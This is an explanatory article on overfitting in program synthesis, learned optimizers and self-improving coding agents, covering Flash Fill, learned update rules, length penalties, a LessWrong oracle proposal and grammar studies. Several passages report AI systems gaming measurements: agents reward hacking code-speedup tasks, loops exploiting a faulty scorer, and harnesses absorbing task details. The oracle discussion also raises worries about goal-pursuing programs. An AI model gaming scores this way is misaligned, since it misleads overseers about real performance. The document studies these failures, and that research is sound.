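# Overfitting in program synthesis and learned optimizers: why a training set of problems can reward memorised solutions

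## Optimizers, problem sets and memorised solutions

Overfitting occurs when a program or model does well on the data that shaped it and markedly worse on new data. For example, an overfitted image classifier gets its training pictures right and new pictures wrong. The same thing can happen in processes that produce problem-solvers, such as program synthesis and the training of learned optimizers. In program synthesis, software searches for a program that meets a specification, fits a set of examples or achieves a high score. A learned optimizer is a problem-solving procedure whose rule comes from training or search on a set of problems rather than being written by hand. Both approaches usually rank candidates by their score on a fixed set of problems, and a candidate can score well on those problems without being able to solve others.

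A problem here is a task with a scorer, which is a procedure that takes a proposed answer and returns a number for its quality. For example, when the problem is planning a delivery route, the scorer adds up the kilometres. An optimizer is a program or trained network that takes a problem and returns an answer, or improves an answer step by step. The outer search proposes candidate programs or optimizers, scores them and selects among them.

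### A program from spreadsheet examples

Microsoft Excel has included a small program synthesizer, Flash Fill, since its 2013 version. The user types the result they want for a row or two, and Excel finds a text-handling program that reproduces those results and previews its output for the remaining rows. *Interactive Program Synthesis* (2017) describes this as programming by examples, and says the method's weakness is that examples are easy to supply but under-specify the program. The scorer only counts how many examples a program reproduces, and many programs reproduce all of them.

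*Automating String Processing in Spreadsheets Using Input-Output Examples* (Gulwani, 2011), the paper behind Flash Fill, describes a typical case from an Excel help forum. A user wanted to extract the telephone number from each row of jumbled text. A human expert replied with a program that took the twelve characters after the first closing bracket. It worked on the kind of row the user had shown but failed on another, which had no bracket. The expert's second program found the first hyphen and took three characters to its left and eight to its right, but it failed on a row containing the name GEDA-MARY. The third looked for any three characters, a hyphen, three more characters, a hyphen and four more, and the user was satisfied. However, all three numbers that Gulwani prints begin with 865, so a variant of the third program that requires those digits gives the same output on these rows.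 Only a number from another area code would distinguish the two programs.

Program synthesis systems make the same mistake. *RobustFill* (2017), which describes a neural network that writes such programs, shows one that extracts a country code by taking the first two digits, which fits the examples but fails on other country codes. Flash Fill guards against this by ranking the programs that fit and choosing the most believable or "simplest", according to the review *From Provable Correctness to Probabilistic Generation* (2025).

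Whether overfitting matters depends on how the program is used afterwards. *Interactive Program Synthesis* notes that Flash Fill's users care about the few rows in front of them, not about the program. If every number in the sheet starts with 865, an over-specific program that assumes this prefix does no harm.

### An update rule for training neural networks

To train a neural network is to adjust its parameters, a long list of numbers θ, so that a loss f(θ), which measures its errors, falls. Plain gradient descent repeats one step:

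θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − α∇f(θₜ)

The gradient ∇f points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and α sets the size of the step. Adam, a widely used refinement, also keeps running averages of past gradients, but it too is a formula that people devised. Andrychowicz, Denil and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent*, replaced the formula with a trained one:

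θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + gₜ(∇f(θₜ), φ)

g is the output of a small recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step, and φ denotes the network's parameters. To set φ, they drew problems at random, ran the rule on them for a number of steps, added up the losses along the way, and adjusted φ to reduce the expected total. In their simplest experiment, each problem was to find the ten numbers θ that minimise ‖Wθ − y‖², with a random matrix W and a random vector y. On freshly drawn W and y, the learned rule clearly outperformed the hand-written rules.

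The outer search in that experiment was gradient descent on φ. Other searches work on program text. In *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023) started from a version of Adam, altered its statements at random, and used the better-scoring programs to produce the next ones. Further selection and simplification led to Lion, an update rule a few lines long. A language model can also propose the programs. In *Contrastive Concept-Tree Search for LLM-Assisted Algorithm Discovery* (2026), the search draws parent programs from an archive, the model writes a new program from them, a scorer rates it, and the result goes back into the archive.

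The survey *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2026) distinguishes between systems that discover a reusable algorithm and systems that solve a single problem instance. A stored answer is enough for a single instance, but memorisation becomes a problem when people expect the result of the search to work on other problems.

### Two places where overfitting can enter

Learned optimizers involve two levels of data. Each problem contains examples, such as the images on which a classifier trains, and an outer search uses a set of problems to choose the optimizer. In *Learning to Optimize Neural Nets*, Li and Malik (2017) say that the learned optimizer should generalize across problems, while the network it trains should generalize across examples within a problem. Rajendran, Irpan and Jang (2020) point out in *Meta-Learning Requires Meta-Augmentation* that this second level of learning adds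 a second source of overfitting.

The telephone program that requires 865 fails at the inner level. It fits the rows it was chosen on but fails on other rows of the same problem. A learned optimizer can fail at the outer level. Andrychowicz and colleagues trained one on a network with a single hidden layer of 20 units that classified handwritten digits. The optimizer still worked well when they doubled the units, and when they added a second layer. It no longer worked well when they changed the units' activation function (the formula that turns a unit's input into its output) from the sigmoid to ReLU, another common choice. This change left the digits the same but made training on them a different problem.

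Such failures are avoidable. Choi, Maulana and Jung (2026), in *Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History*, trained an update rule on four networks of under 10,000 parameters each, then applied it unchanged to language, vision and graph models outside its training set. It gave higher average test accuracy than Adam in all nine graph comparisons. Adam ran with default settings throughout, so the margin over a carefully tuned Adam may well be smaller.

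Overfitting arises in the same way at both levels, whether the sample is the rows of the spreadsheet or the whole problems used to select an optimizer. When many candidates are compared by their scores on a finite sample, some score well for reasons that hold only in that sample, and a longer search has more chances to find one of them. An optimizer can overfit to its training problems even if it isn't a neural network. In *Practical tradeoffs between memory, compute, and performance in learned optimizers*, Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2022) tuned the settings of a hand-written optimizer on one problem and applied the best settings to four others. They saw signs of overfitting to the first problem on two of the four.

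Researchers call overfitting at the outer level meta-overfitting, but they don't always mean the same thing by it. In their survey *Meta-Learning in Neural Networks*, Hospedales, Antoniou and colleagues (2020) use the term for any case in which what a system learned on its source tasks fails to carry over to the target tasks. They consider this relatively common, especially when there are few source tasks. Chen and colleagues use the term only when the score on the search's own problems keeps rising while the score on separate problems falls. The narrower sense is more useful because anyone with the two score curves can check for it.

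### Ten puzzles

A toy example shows how little one can conclude from a score alone. Each problem is a number, and the task is to name a whole number that divides it, other than 1 and the number itself. The scorer does the division and awards one point if there is no remainder. The training problems are 91, 143, 187, 221, 247, 299, 323, 391, 437 and 667.

One candidate program contains a table with ten entries (91 → 7, 143 → 11 and so on) and returns nothing for a number outside it. The other is a short search routine that tries 2, 3, 4 and so on until one divides the number. Both score 10 out of 10. An outer search that uses only these scores ranks the two equally, and if it breaks ties by running time, it may well pick the table, because looking up an answer is quick.

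On ten new puzzles (209, 253, 319, 377, 403, 493, 527, 551, 589 and 713), the table scores 0 and the search routine scores 10. The generalization gap is the score on the training problems minus the score on new problems, so it is 10 − 0 = 10 for the table and 10 − 10 = 0 for the routine.

The gap is always relative to a particular source of new problems. Under a time limit, the routine would fail on the product of two hundred-digit primes, and its gap on a set of such numbers would be as large as the table's. The optimizer that coped with 40 units and failed with ReLU is a real example, since its gap was small or large depending on which new problems it was tested on.

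### Three things that people call memorising

The table stores answers explicitly. A neural network can memorise answers just as crudely, but this is harder to spot because they are spread over its weights. Rajendran and colleagues studied systems that receive a few labelled images from a new task and must then label another image. If the training tasks never contradict one another, so that a dog has the label 0 every time it appears, the network can memorise the labels and ignore the labelled images. It then has no way to work out the labels in a new task. They tested this on Mini-ImageNet, a collection of 100 image classes, with five classes per task and one labelled image for each. With fixed labels, accuracy was 30%, compared with 20% for random guessing. Accuracy rose to 43% when they kept the same groups of classes but shuffled the labels within each group, so that memorising the labels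 no longer worked. *Improving Generalization in Meta-learning via Task Augmentation* (2020) describes overfitting every training task as a trivial solution for a sufficiently powerful model.

A candidate can also exploit a pattern in the training set without storing a list of answers. If all ten training puzzles had been multiples of 13, a program that always answers 13 would have scored 10. The same program scores 2 on the ten new puzzles, where it is correct only for 377 and 403.

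Something very close to this has happened with published optimizers. Many standard test functions in evolutionary computation, a family of search methods that work by variation and selection, have their best point at the origin, in the middle of the permitted range. A method with a built-in pull towards the middle therefore finds it easily. In *The Evolutionary Computation Methods No One Should Use*, Kůdela (2023) ran 90 methods on 13 such functions, then moved each function by a tenth of its range and ran them again. A sound method should do about equally well both times. Kůdela divided each method's error after the move by its error before, and took the geometric mean of these ratios over the 13 functions, which dampens single outliers. The result was 0.97 for Differential Evolution, from 1997, and about 74,000 for the Runge Kutta Optimizer, from 2021. Kůdela flagged the 47 methods that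 scored above 10. That threshold is a rule of thumb, and a few methods only just exceeded it, but 37 had ratios above 1,000.

People designed these methods without automatic search, but authors, reviewers and users who judge methods by their results on the same few functions together act much like an outer search, with the same weakness. This can lead to a poor choice of optimizer in practice. *Hybrid metaheuristics for architectural design optimization under small evaluation and wall-clock budgets* (2026) compared optimizers for building design, including Harris Hawks Optimization, one of the methods Kůdela had flagged. It would have been the first choice based on 30-dimensional functions centred in the usual way, but it came last when the same functions were shifted and rotated, and it finished in the lower half on three engineering problems.

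The third meaning of "memorising" is recalling answers from earlier training data, which can happen when a language model proposes the candidates. The model's training text may contain the test problems or their solutions, which is known as contamination, and the model may then reproduce a solution it could not have worked out. The recalled solution may even be a general algorithm, in which case the program does well on new problems and has no generalization gap. Testing on new puzzles of the same kind therefore exposes a stored table of answers but not a recalled algorithm. Success through recall is poor evidence that the same system could find an algorithm for a problem nobody has solved.

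### Description length and the division of the problems

Description length is the number of bits needed to write a program down in a fixed code. In the toy case, every training number is below 1,024 and fits in 10 bits, and every stored divisor is below 32 and fits in 5. Each table entry therefore takes 15 bits, and the ten entries take 150, on top of the instructions for looking them up. A hundred puzzles would need 1,500 bits of entries, while the search routine would stay the same length. A length penalty, an amount subtracted from the score in proportion to description length, therefore counts against large tables. It would not count against the program that always answers 13, which is shorter than the search routine. Chen and colleagues use a rougher measure, program length, to estimate complexity, on the grounds that simpler programs often generalize better.

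The other common safeguard is to divide the problems into three groups. The outer search uses scores on the training problems. The people running it use validation problems to choose among the candidates it finds, or to decide when to stop. They use held-out problems only at the end, to test the result. Andrychowicz and colleagues followed this scheme. At intervals they froze the optimizer and measured its loss on validation problems, then kept the version with the lowest loss and reported its performance on freshly drawn test problems. The third group is necessary because choosing by validation score is also a selection on a finite sample. The winner's validation score therefore tends to overstate how well it performs, especially when many versions are compared.

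## A worked proposal: score minus program length

One early proposal uses both of these safeguards and includes enough code to work out by hand what its length penalty would do. On 26 February 2012, a user named jacobt posted *Yet another safe oracle AI proposal* on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence. The forum's *Oracle AI* page describes an oracle as a very capable system that only answers questions. The post proposed growing one for problems whose answers a computer can check quickly, such as protein folding, proof search and hardware design. Much of the discussion was about whether the result would be dangerous, but the proposal also relied on the claim that an optimizer with a short program and a high score on a varied sample of problems should do very well on new ones.

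### The four parts

The first part is a set of training problems. Each has a scorer that rates answers from 0 to 1 and a penalty rate for running time. In jacobt's example, the problem is to pick some of the numbers 4, 5, −3, −5, −6 and 9 that sum to zero. Picking 4, 5, −3 and −6 scores 1, and a wrong choice scores 0. Each step of computation subtracts a millionth of a point, so a program that needs 200,000 steps loses 0.2, and one still running after a million steps gets nothing.

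The second part is the optimizer, a single program that has to handle all the problems. People write the first version. The third part scores optimizers:

S = max(0, (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N − 0.1 L) / N)

Here sᵢ is the score on problem i after the time penalty, L is the program's compressed length, and N is the number of training problems.

The fourth part is a loop that has the optimizer write a program with a high S. If the new program scores even slightly higher than the current one, it replaces the current one. Otherwise, the loop halves the time penalty for this task, which gives the optimizer twice as long on the next attempt. People can also contribute changes, as long as they raise S.

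jacobt included the length penalty because the best optimizer would otherwise "just return the best-known human-created solutions" to the training problems. The post leaves the right size of the penalty open. Too large a penalty makes the optimizer simple and stupid, and too small a one lets it overfit. jacobt suggested finding the value in pilot trials on withheld problems, but wasn't sure that a good balance exists.

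### What a stored answer costs

The code does not give a unit for L, but the post's summary uses bits. If L is in bits, adding a stored answer of b bits to the program raises the penalty by 0.1b and the total score by at most 1. N divides both amounts, so it does not affect the comparison. Storing the answer increases the objective only when 0.1b is less than the score gained, so it never helps at 10 bits or more.

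Recording which of six numbers to select takes 6 bits, one for each number. The penalty for storing that answer is 0.6, and solving the problem can add 1 to the score, so storing it raises the score if the program has no shorter way to solve the problem. A 50-bit answer carries a penalty of 5, so storing it always lowers the score. The program also needs bits to recognise which problem it has been given. Each entry in the table of ten divisors described earlier took 15 bits, 10 of them to identify the number, so each would carry a penalty of 1.5, which would eliminate the table.

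The penalty works against memorisation for the problems jacobt had in mind, because a protein structure or a mathematical proof takes far more than 10 bits to encode. It is weaker when the answer is yes or no, or a choice among a few settings.

The penalty also excludes good optimizers that are long. With 1,000 training problems, a program can earn at most 1,000 points before the penalty, so any program over 10,000 bits scores zero. That limit is 1,250 bytes, perhaps a hundred lines of ordinary code after compression. Yet the post asks for a very good human-written optimizer as the starting point. If that optimizer is 100,000 bits long and solves all 1,000 problems, its penalty is 10,000 points and its score is zero. A 500-bit program that solves only 60 of the problems scores (60 − 50)/1,000 = 0.01, so the loop would replace the good optimizer with it.

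Lowering the penalty helps with this but also makes longer answers worth memorising. With 1,000 problems and a penalty of 0.001 points per bit, programs of up to a million bits can score above zero, but answers of up to 1,000 bits can be worth storing. With N problems, the longest program with a positive score is N times as long as the longest answer worth storing, whatever the penalty. Allowing large programs while still discouraging memorisation requires more problems.

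### Where a general method overtakes a table

Suppose a table needs 300 bits of lookup code plus 6 bits per problem, including the bits used to recognise the problem, while a general method needs 3,000 bits for any number of problems. Suppose also that both solve every training problem in negligible time. For N problems, the two programs are equally long when 300 + 6N = 3,000, which gives N = 450.

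| Training problems | Length of table (bits) | Score of table | Score of general method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 900 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 450 | 3,000 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 1,000 | 6,300 | 0.37 | 0.70 |
| 10,000 | 60,300 | 0.40 | 0.97 |

With 100 problems, the rule gives the table a higher score than the method, even though the table is useless on new problems. As the set grows, the table's score approaches 0.4 and the method's approaches 1. The result depends on the program's length relative to the number of problems, a ratio that also appears in proved bounds on generalization.

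### The charge for running time

Looking up a stored answer is faster than searching for one, so the time penalty works against the length penalty. If the general method loses t points per problem to running time and the table loses nothing, the method needs 270/(0.6 − t) problems to match the table's score, instead of 450. That is 900 problems at t = 0.3 and 2,700 at t = 0.5. When t is 0.6 or more, the table scores higher however many problems there are. At the rate in jacobt's example, one stored bit carries the same penalty as 100,000 steps, so a 6-bit entry is worth storing once the search for the answer takes more than 600,000 steps.

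The highest-scoring program may combine search and memorisation. It can search for the easy answers and store the ones that are slow to find, or store only part of an answer. Suppose a problem has a 20-bit answer and a search takes ten steps to test each candidate. Testing every candidate would take over ten million steps, ten times the limit, and storing the whole answer would subtract 2 points from the score. But if the program stores 6 of the 20 bits, only 16,384 candidates remain. Testing them subtracts 0.16 points and storing the 6 bits subtracts 0.6, which leaves a net gain of 0.24 points, though the stored bits don't help on a new problem.

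Because the loop keeps doubling its time allowance after failures, an optimizer could also obtain such entries by working through the training problems slowly, once, and writing the results into its successor. *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, an essay on when trained systems come to perform search themselves, similarly argues that in machine learning, when training uses far more computation than running the model, it is generally better to do most of the optimization during training and end up with a network of finely tuned heuristics. The essay names Go, chess and shogi as games where this approach already runs into problems.

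### Objections and replies

Readers questioned whether a high training score would lead to success on new problems. One said the argument made a huge assumption and compared the system to hill climbing, a search that accepts only improvements and can get stuck on a solution that is only locally best. jacobt conceded that "more theory here is required", but thought it at least plausible that some trade-off between complexity and performance would let the system generalize.

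Another commenter pointed out that no optimizer can keep getting better on every possible set of problems just because it has more time. jacobt accepted that the training problems must be somewhat similar to the future ones, and added that if the training problems are varied enough, only very general techniques should score well.

The arithmetic supports only part of that reply. Variety does count against a shortcut that many problems share, such as always answering 13. But it doesn't make a stored answer any longer, and it may well lengthen the general method, which has to handle more kinds of problem. A varied set therefore also has to be large. If the general method doubles in length to 6,000 bits, it is shorter than the table above only when the set has more than 950 problems, up from 450.

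A third objection was that a complexity penalty would favour a program that pursues goals. One commenter argued that general-purpose modelling and goal-seeking take less code than a long list of particular behaviours. Such a program might solve new problems well and still do things nobody selected for. In another exchange, jacobt allowed that a program with some other goal might also optimize well, but did not know how likely this was, since the goal of just solving the problems is itself simple.

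The penalty also doesn't protect against a faulty scorer, and the post's own example has one. The code that checks the six numbers never tests whether the chosen positions are distinct, so an answer that picks 4 three times and −3 four times sums to zero and earns full marks. A short program can repeat this trick, without any search, on any list with a positive and a negative whole number. Both penalties favour such a program, and it would score just as well on held-out problems with the same scorer. jacobt considered scoring errors and noted that the complexity penalty could favour a general way of exploiting them over a complicated special case. The post's remedy is to disconnect the computer from the internet while the optimizer runs, which limits the harm but doesn't correct the score.

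### Systems that improve their own code

*Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues, 2023) describes a loop much like jacobt's, in which a language model proposes the changes. A short program, the improver, prompts the model for better versions of another program and returns the highest-scoring one. The loop then runs the improver on its own code to raise its average score over the training tasks, with no deduction for length.

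The training task was to infer a hidden rule about strings of ten bits from partly mislabelled examples. With GPT-4, one to three rounds of self-improvement raised the average result on 50 instances that the loop had not used, but results got worse with the weaker models GPT-3.5 and Mixtral. Zelikman and colleagues then tried one of the better improvers on five other tasks, and it beat the original improver on all five. The score rose from 21.2% to 75.1% on 3-SAT, a standard logic puzzle, but only from 20.6% to 22.1% on a version of the quadratic assignment problem, which places facilities at locations.

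The loop had little opportunity to memorise, because the prompts it used to improve itself contained placeholders where the task would go. GPT-4 also contributed to the transfer by writing the solutions to the new tasks. However, an early version of the scorer accepted predictions in an array of the wrong shape and reported an accuracy of over 1,000%.

More recent systems apply the idea to coding agents. A coding agent consists of a language model and a harness, the code that supplies the model's prompts, tools, memory and control logic. The loop rewrites the harness and usually leaves the model unchanged. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025) describes an agent that tries to improve its cost and speed as well as its benchmark performance, which is similar to jacobt's time penalty. In *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025), a language model reads the logs of an agent's attempts at benchmark tasks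 and suggests changes to the agent's code. Details of particular tasks can therefore get into the harness, which the placeholders in Zelikman and colleagues' system prevented.

*SelfImprove-Bench* (2026) counts a gain as self-improvement to the extent that it persists on unseen tasks, and as "task fitting" to the extent that it is confined to the training tasks. Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026) report figures for both in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*. They ran the Darwin Gödel Machine and a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a software engineering benchmark, and compared them with their own system, ELITE. ELITE builds several modified agents, inspects the code and combines the compatible changes. It checks that the result runs, but receives no task scores. The table gives the change from the same initial agent, in percentage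 points, averaged over three runs with DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

| System | SWE-bench Pro, the 60 tasks | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | +26.7 | −0.7 | −1.3 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | +28.3 | +1.3 | +0.7 |
| ELITE | +25.6 | +9.3 | +5.3 |

Overfitting can explain only part of the difference between the first column and the others, because ELITE also gained 16 points more on Pro than on Verified without seeing any scores. Pro evidently had more room for improvement from this starting point. The gaps for the two score-driven systems exceeded ELITE's by about 11 points on Verified and 7 or 8 on Polyglot, and this excess is a better estimate of the effect of selecting on those 60 tasks. With a second model, Qwen-3.7-Plus, the contrast was milder. The Huxley-Gödel Machine gained 6 points on Verified and 8 on Polyglot, although that was a single run.

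One of Ren and colleagues' variants isolates the selection step by generating the same kind of modified agents as ELITE but keeping whichever scored best on 30 Pro tasks. Its score on Pro rose to 91.7%, above ELITE's 85.6%, but its score on Polyglot fell slightly, from the starting agent's 64.0% to 62.0%. This too was a single run.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, found that evolving a harness helped little even on the tasks used in the search. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks, the evolved harness solved 69.7% at the first attempt, compared with 67.6% for the original. The original harness solved 82.0% when it was given five attempts at each task and any that passed the tests was kept. Evolved harnesses also generalized only to a limited extent to held-out tasks from the same benchmark. *Do Agent Optimizers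 Compound?* (2026) reports a similar pattern for GEPA, a method that evolves prompts, with strong gains on the first set of tasks and weak or negative transfer to the next.

One response is to increase the variety, as jacobt suggested. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) draws each training batch from five benchmarks in different domains, so an edit has to work for all of them. Another is to leave task scores out of the loop, as ELITE does. *SelfSearch* (2026) has an agent modify itself using only records of its earlier self-modifications, and the resulting harness reached 82.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.1. Answers can also be in the starting files before the loop begins, so *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026) uses scripts to search those files for held-out identifiers, tuned parameter values and high-precision numbers from answer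 keys.

Selection by score can still produce gains that carry over. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), an agent proposed 99 rewrites of its own code over eight days. Each version worked on machine learning and programming problems with a fixed budget. It could see a public score as it worked, but the loop kept or rejected it based on a private score from separate data. The loop kept seven rewrites, and the private score rose from 0.703 to 0.778.

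The final agent beat the initial one on all four benchmarks outside the loop, including a weather-forecasting task unlike anything it had trained on. But an agent from about halfway through the run did even better on two of them, so the later gains did not carry over to all four. Srikanth and colleagues also had the agents speed up small pieces of graphics-processor code, then checked whether the code was still faster inside a real training program. The share of cases they classed as reward hacking, meaning a measured gain without the intended benefit, fell from 55% for the initial agent to 32% for the final one.

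Their loop penalised computation but not program length, and the final agent was complex and hard to interpret. One of its rules was supposed to stop it from choosing a solution with a lucky high score. When Srikanth and colleagues replayed the rule over the held-out runs, it had never changed a choice. A length penalty would have rewarded deleting the rule.

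## Why a richer programming language makes wrong programs harder to rule out

Besides penalising length, one can restrict the language in which a search writes its programs, so that many wrong programs, including tables of answers, cannot be written. In *Overfitting in Synthesis*, Padhi, Millstein and colleagues (2019) studied what happens as that restriction loosens. They used synthesizers with a checker that decides whether a program is right for every possible input, so they could count the wrong guesses made before the right one.

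### Guess, check and repeat

In syntax-guided synthesis, the user supplies a specification and a grammar. The specification is a logical formula that the program must satisfy on every input. The grammar defines the expressions the synthesizer may use.

Many tools solve such problems with a loop called counterexample-guided synthesis, which starts with no examples. In each round, a learner proposes an expression that fits the examples collected so far. A checker then either proves that the expression meets the specification or returns a counterexample, which is an input on which the expression is wrong, together with a correct output. The learner adds the counterexample to its examples and starts another round.

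The tasks in the experiment came from software verification. In one, x starts at 0 and y starts at m, where m lies between 0 and n. While x is less than n, a loop adds 1 to x, and then adds 1 to y if x is now greater than m. The aim is to prove that y equals n at the end. The proof needs an invariant, a statement about m, n, x and y that is true at the start, stays true after every pass, and implies y = n when the loop stops. A candidate invariant can fit a few examples and still fail one of these conditions.

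### Counting the wrong candidates

Padhi and colleagues define the potential for overfitting, Ω, as the number of expressions in the grammar that fit all the examples but break the specification:

Ω(S, Z) = |{e ∈ E : e fits every example in Z but does not solve S}|

Here S is the problem, Z is the set of examples and E is the grammar.

There are 2³ = 8 functions from three possible inputs to the outputs 0 and 1. Each can be written as its three outputs in order, from 000 to 111. If the specification requires 011 and the grammar has one expression for each function, seven candidates are wrong before any examples are given. The example "the first input gives 0" leaves 000, 001, 010 and 011, so three wrong candidates remain. Adding "the second input gives 1" leaves 010 and 011, so one wrong candidate remains. A third example, "the third input gives 1", is needed to rule out 010.

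A smaller grammar might contain only the functions whose outputs never decrease: 000, 001, 011 and 111. The first example then leaves two wrong candidates and the second leaves none. Padhi and colleagues proved more generally that, with the same specification and examples, if E₁ ⊆ E₂, then Ω for E₁ is at most Ω for E₂, because every wrong candidate in the smaller grammar is also in the larger one. But a small grammar may also lack the right answer. If the specification had required 010, none of the non-decreasing functions would have satisfied it.

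The count Ω is less informative for realistic grammars. If the grammar has an "and", joining a wrong expression to itself produces another wrong expression, so Ω is either zero or infinite unless we cap the length of expressions. Ω also doesn't measure the chance of a wrong guess, because that chance also depends on the order in which the learner tries the candidates.

### A limit on every learner

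Padhi and colleagues also proved a no-free-lunch theorem, the usual name for a result that rules out one method being best on every problem. Let X be a finite set of inputs, Y a finite set of outputs, and m a number of examples smaller than |X|, the number of inputs. Suppose the grammar can express more than

t(m) = Σᵢ₌₀ᵐ |X|! · |Y|ⁱ / (|X| − i)!

different functions. Then for every learner there is a problem that has a solution in the grammar but that this learner cannot solve with m examples, even if the checker picks the most helpful ones. Some other learner can solve the same problem with m examples.

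The proof is a counting argument. A deterministic learner's next proposal depends only on the counterexamples it has received. There are t(m) possible sequences of up to m counterexamples, so the learner can make at most t(m) different proposals. If the grammar has more functions than that, the learner never proposes at least one of them, and it fails on a specification that requires that function. Another learner that always starts with that function solves the same problem on its first proposal.

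With three inputs and two outputs, t(1) = 1 + 6 = 7. The full grammar has eight functions, so no learner can find all of them from a single example. But t(2) = 31, so the theorem does not rule out finding all eight from two examples, and some learners can do this. For example, a learner can start with 000 and then propose 110, 011 or 101, depending on whether the counterexample concerns the first, second or third input. If the checker picks helpful counterexamples, a second one is enough to reach any of the other four functions. Padhi and colleagues remark that a grammar containing every function always leaves some problem that requires all |X| examples. This is true if the checker picks unhelpful counterexamples, but it is too strong under their own definition.

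A companion theorem gives a similar threshold for overfitting. If the grammar can express more than |X|! · |Y|ᵐ / (m! (|X| − m)!) functions, there is a problem for which any m examples leave at least one wrong candidate. Both theorems have versions for infinitely many inputs, but these require the grammar to express uncountably many functions. They do not apply to ordinary programming languages, which can express only countably many functions because every program is a finite string of symbols.

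### Five tools and six grammars

Padhi and colleagues ran five tools (CVC4, EUSolver, LoopInvGen, SketchAC and Stoch) on 180 invariant problems, 127 of them from the 2018 edition of an annual synthesis competition. They ran each tool on every problem with each of six grammars, for up to 30 minutes per run. The simplest grammar, Equalities, can only express that two values are equal. The next four add comparisons such as "less than" (Intervals), addition and subtraction (Octagons), multiplication by a constant (Polyhedra) and multiplication of variables (Polynomials). The last, Peano, allows arbitrary integer arithmetic.

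Every tool failed with richer grammars on some problems it had solved with a simpler one. CVC4 failed on 21 such problems when the grammar included multiplication by a constant, and LoopInvGen failed on 10 when the grammar included multiplication of variables.

A richer grammar can slow a tool down because there are more expressions to search and because more wrong ones fit the examples, which leads to extra rounds. To separate these effects, Padhi and colleagues counted the rounds in LoopInvGen and compared successful runs on the same problem with different grammars. The run with the richer grammar was slower in 65% of the pairs. Of those pairs, the richer grammar took the same number of rounds in 67%, more in 27% and fewer in 6%.

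Most slowdowns therefore came from the larger search space. Slower runs with extra rounds, the sign of overfitting, made up about 18% of all pairs. These figures cover one tool and leave out runs that never finished, so they don't show how often overfitting caused a failure.

For the loop with x and y described above, LoopInvGen's results were:

| Grammar | Rounds | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
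| Equalities | no solution | no solution |
| Intervals | 19 | 0.32 |
| Octagons | 57 | 2.49 |
| Polyhedra | 57 | 2.48 |
| Polynomials | 76 | 55.3 |
| Peano | 88 | 68.0 |

LoopInvGen found the same invariant with Polyhedra and with Peano: n ≥ y, y ≥ x, and either m = y or x is at least as large as both m and y. This invariant needs only comparisons, which the Intervals grammar already has, and none of the extra arithmetic. One of the intermediate guesses with Peano did use that arithmetic, in the condition x²y > 1. Extra rounds explain only a small part of the slowdown from Intervals to Peano. The number of rounds rose less than fivefold, but each round took about 46 times as long, so the total time rose more than 200-fold.

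LoopInvGen's underlying search already tries shorter expressions first. This preference did not prevent the extra rounds, because each new operator makes some wrong expressions short.

### Trying the simple grammars first

Padhi and colleagues' first remedy, PLearn, runs several copies of a tool in parallel, each with a different grammar up to the richest one allowed, and takes the first solution. Without PLearn, failures fell at first and then rose as the grammar grew. PLearn reduced failures for all five tools at a given grammar level, and failures then tended to fall as the grammar grew. The drawback is that PLearn needs more computing power, because it runs up to six copies of a tool, and a single copy of SketchAC already uses nine threads.

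The second remedy, hybrid enumeration, searches all the grammars in a single thread and never tries the same expression twice. A grammar with c symbols has very roughly cᵏ expressions of length k, and the search goes through the combinations of grammar and length in order of cᵏ. If one grammar has 8 symbols and a larger one has 16, the search tries five-symbol expressions from the smaller grammar (8⁵ = 32,768) before four-symbol expressions that need the larger one (16⁴ = 65,536). This is the same as ordering expressions by description length. Each symbol takes 3 bits in the smaller grammar and 4 in the larger, so the five-symbol expressions take 15 bits and the four-symbol ones take 16.

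With hybrid enumeration, LoopInvGen also failed less often as the grammar grew, and its median running time stayed within 4% of the original's. PLearn used about 5.5 times as much computing time with the Peano grammar. The new version solved 117 of the competition's problems in 429 seconds, including two that no entrant had solved. The version that won the competition solved 115 in 2,191 seconds. Both remedies reduce the search space as well as the number of wrong candidates, so these results do not show how much of the gain came from less overfitting.

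Another approach is to trim the grammar before the search begins. *Grammar Filtering For Syntax-Guided Synthesis* (2020) describes a system that predicts which symbols will slow the search and removes them. The filtering was conservative enough to cause no new timeouts.

### When the examples are the whole specification

In these experiments, the checker rejects every wrong program, so overfitting slows the tool and sometimes prevents it from finding an answer within the time limit. Padhi and colleagues exclude programming-by-examples systems such as Flash Fill from their definition of overfitting, because those systems count any program that fits the examples as correct.

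Chan, Polgreen and Seshia (2020), in *Gradient Descent over Metagrammars for Syntax-Guided Synthesis*, found this difference when they added the constants in each problem's statement to its grammar. On 705 problems specified only by examples, the number solved by the solver CVC4 rose from 244 to 556, and its average time fell from 33 seconds to 1. They discounted this result because the constants let the solver build large look-up tables. On 850 problems with logical specifications, the same change raised the number solved only from 441 to 447. The constants may also have helped the solver find some genuine solutions.

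An outer search over optimizers usually has the same limitation as the example-only solver. Its scorer can check an optimizer's answer to a given problem, but no part of the search looks for problems on which the optimizer would fail.

Where such a checker exists, it also helps language models. Liu, Sala and colleagues (2026), in *Counterexample Guided Learning in the Large using Reasoning Agents*, asked the model gpt-oss-120b to infer regular expressions, which are patterns that describe sets of strings. The checker compared each guess with the hidden target and returned counterexamples, which are strings on which the two disagreed. On the hardest group of simple patterns, the success rate was 3.2% with randomly chosen examples and 23.8% with counterexamples. It reached 38.1% when the model could also reflect on its errors and repair its guesses.

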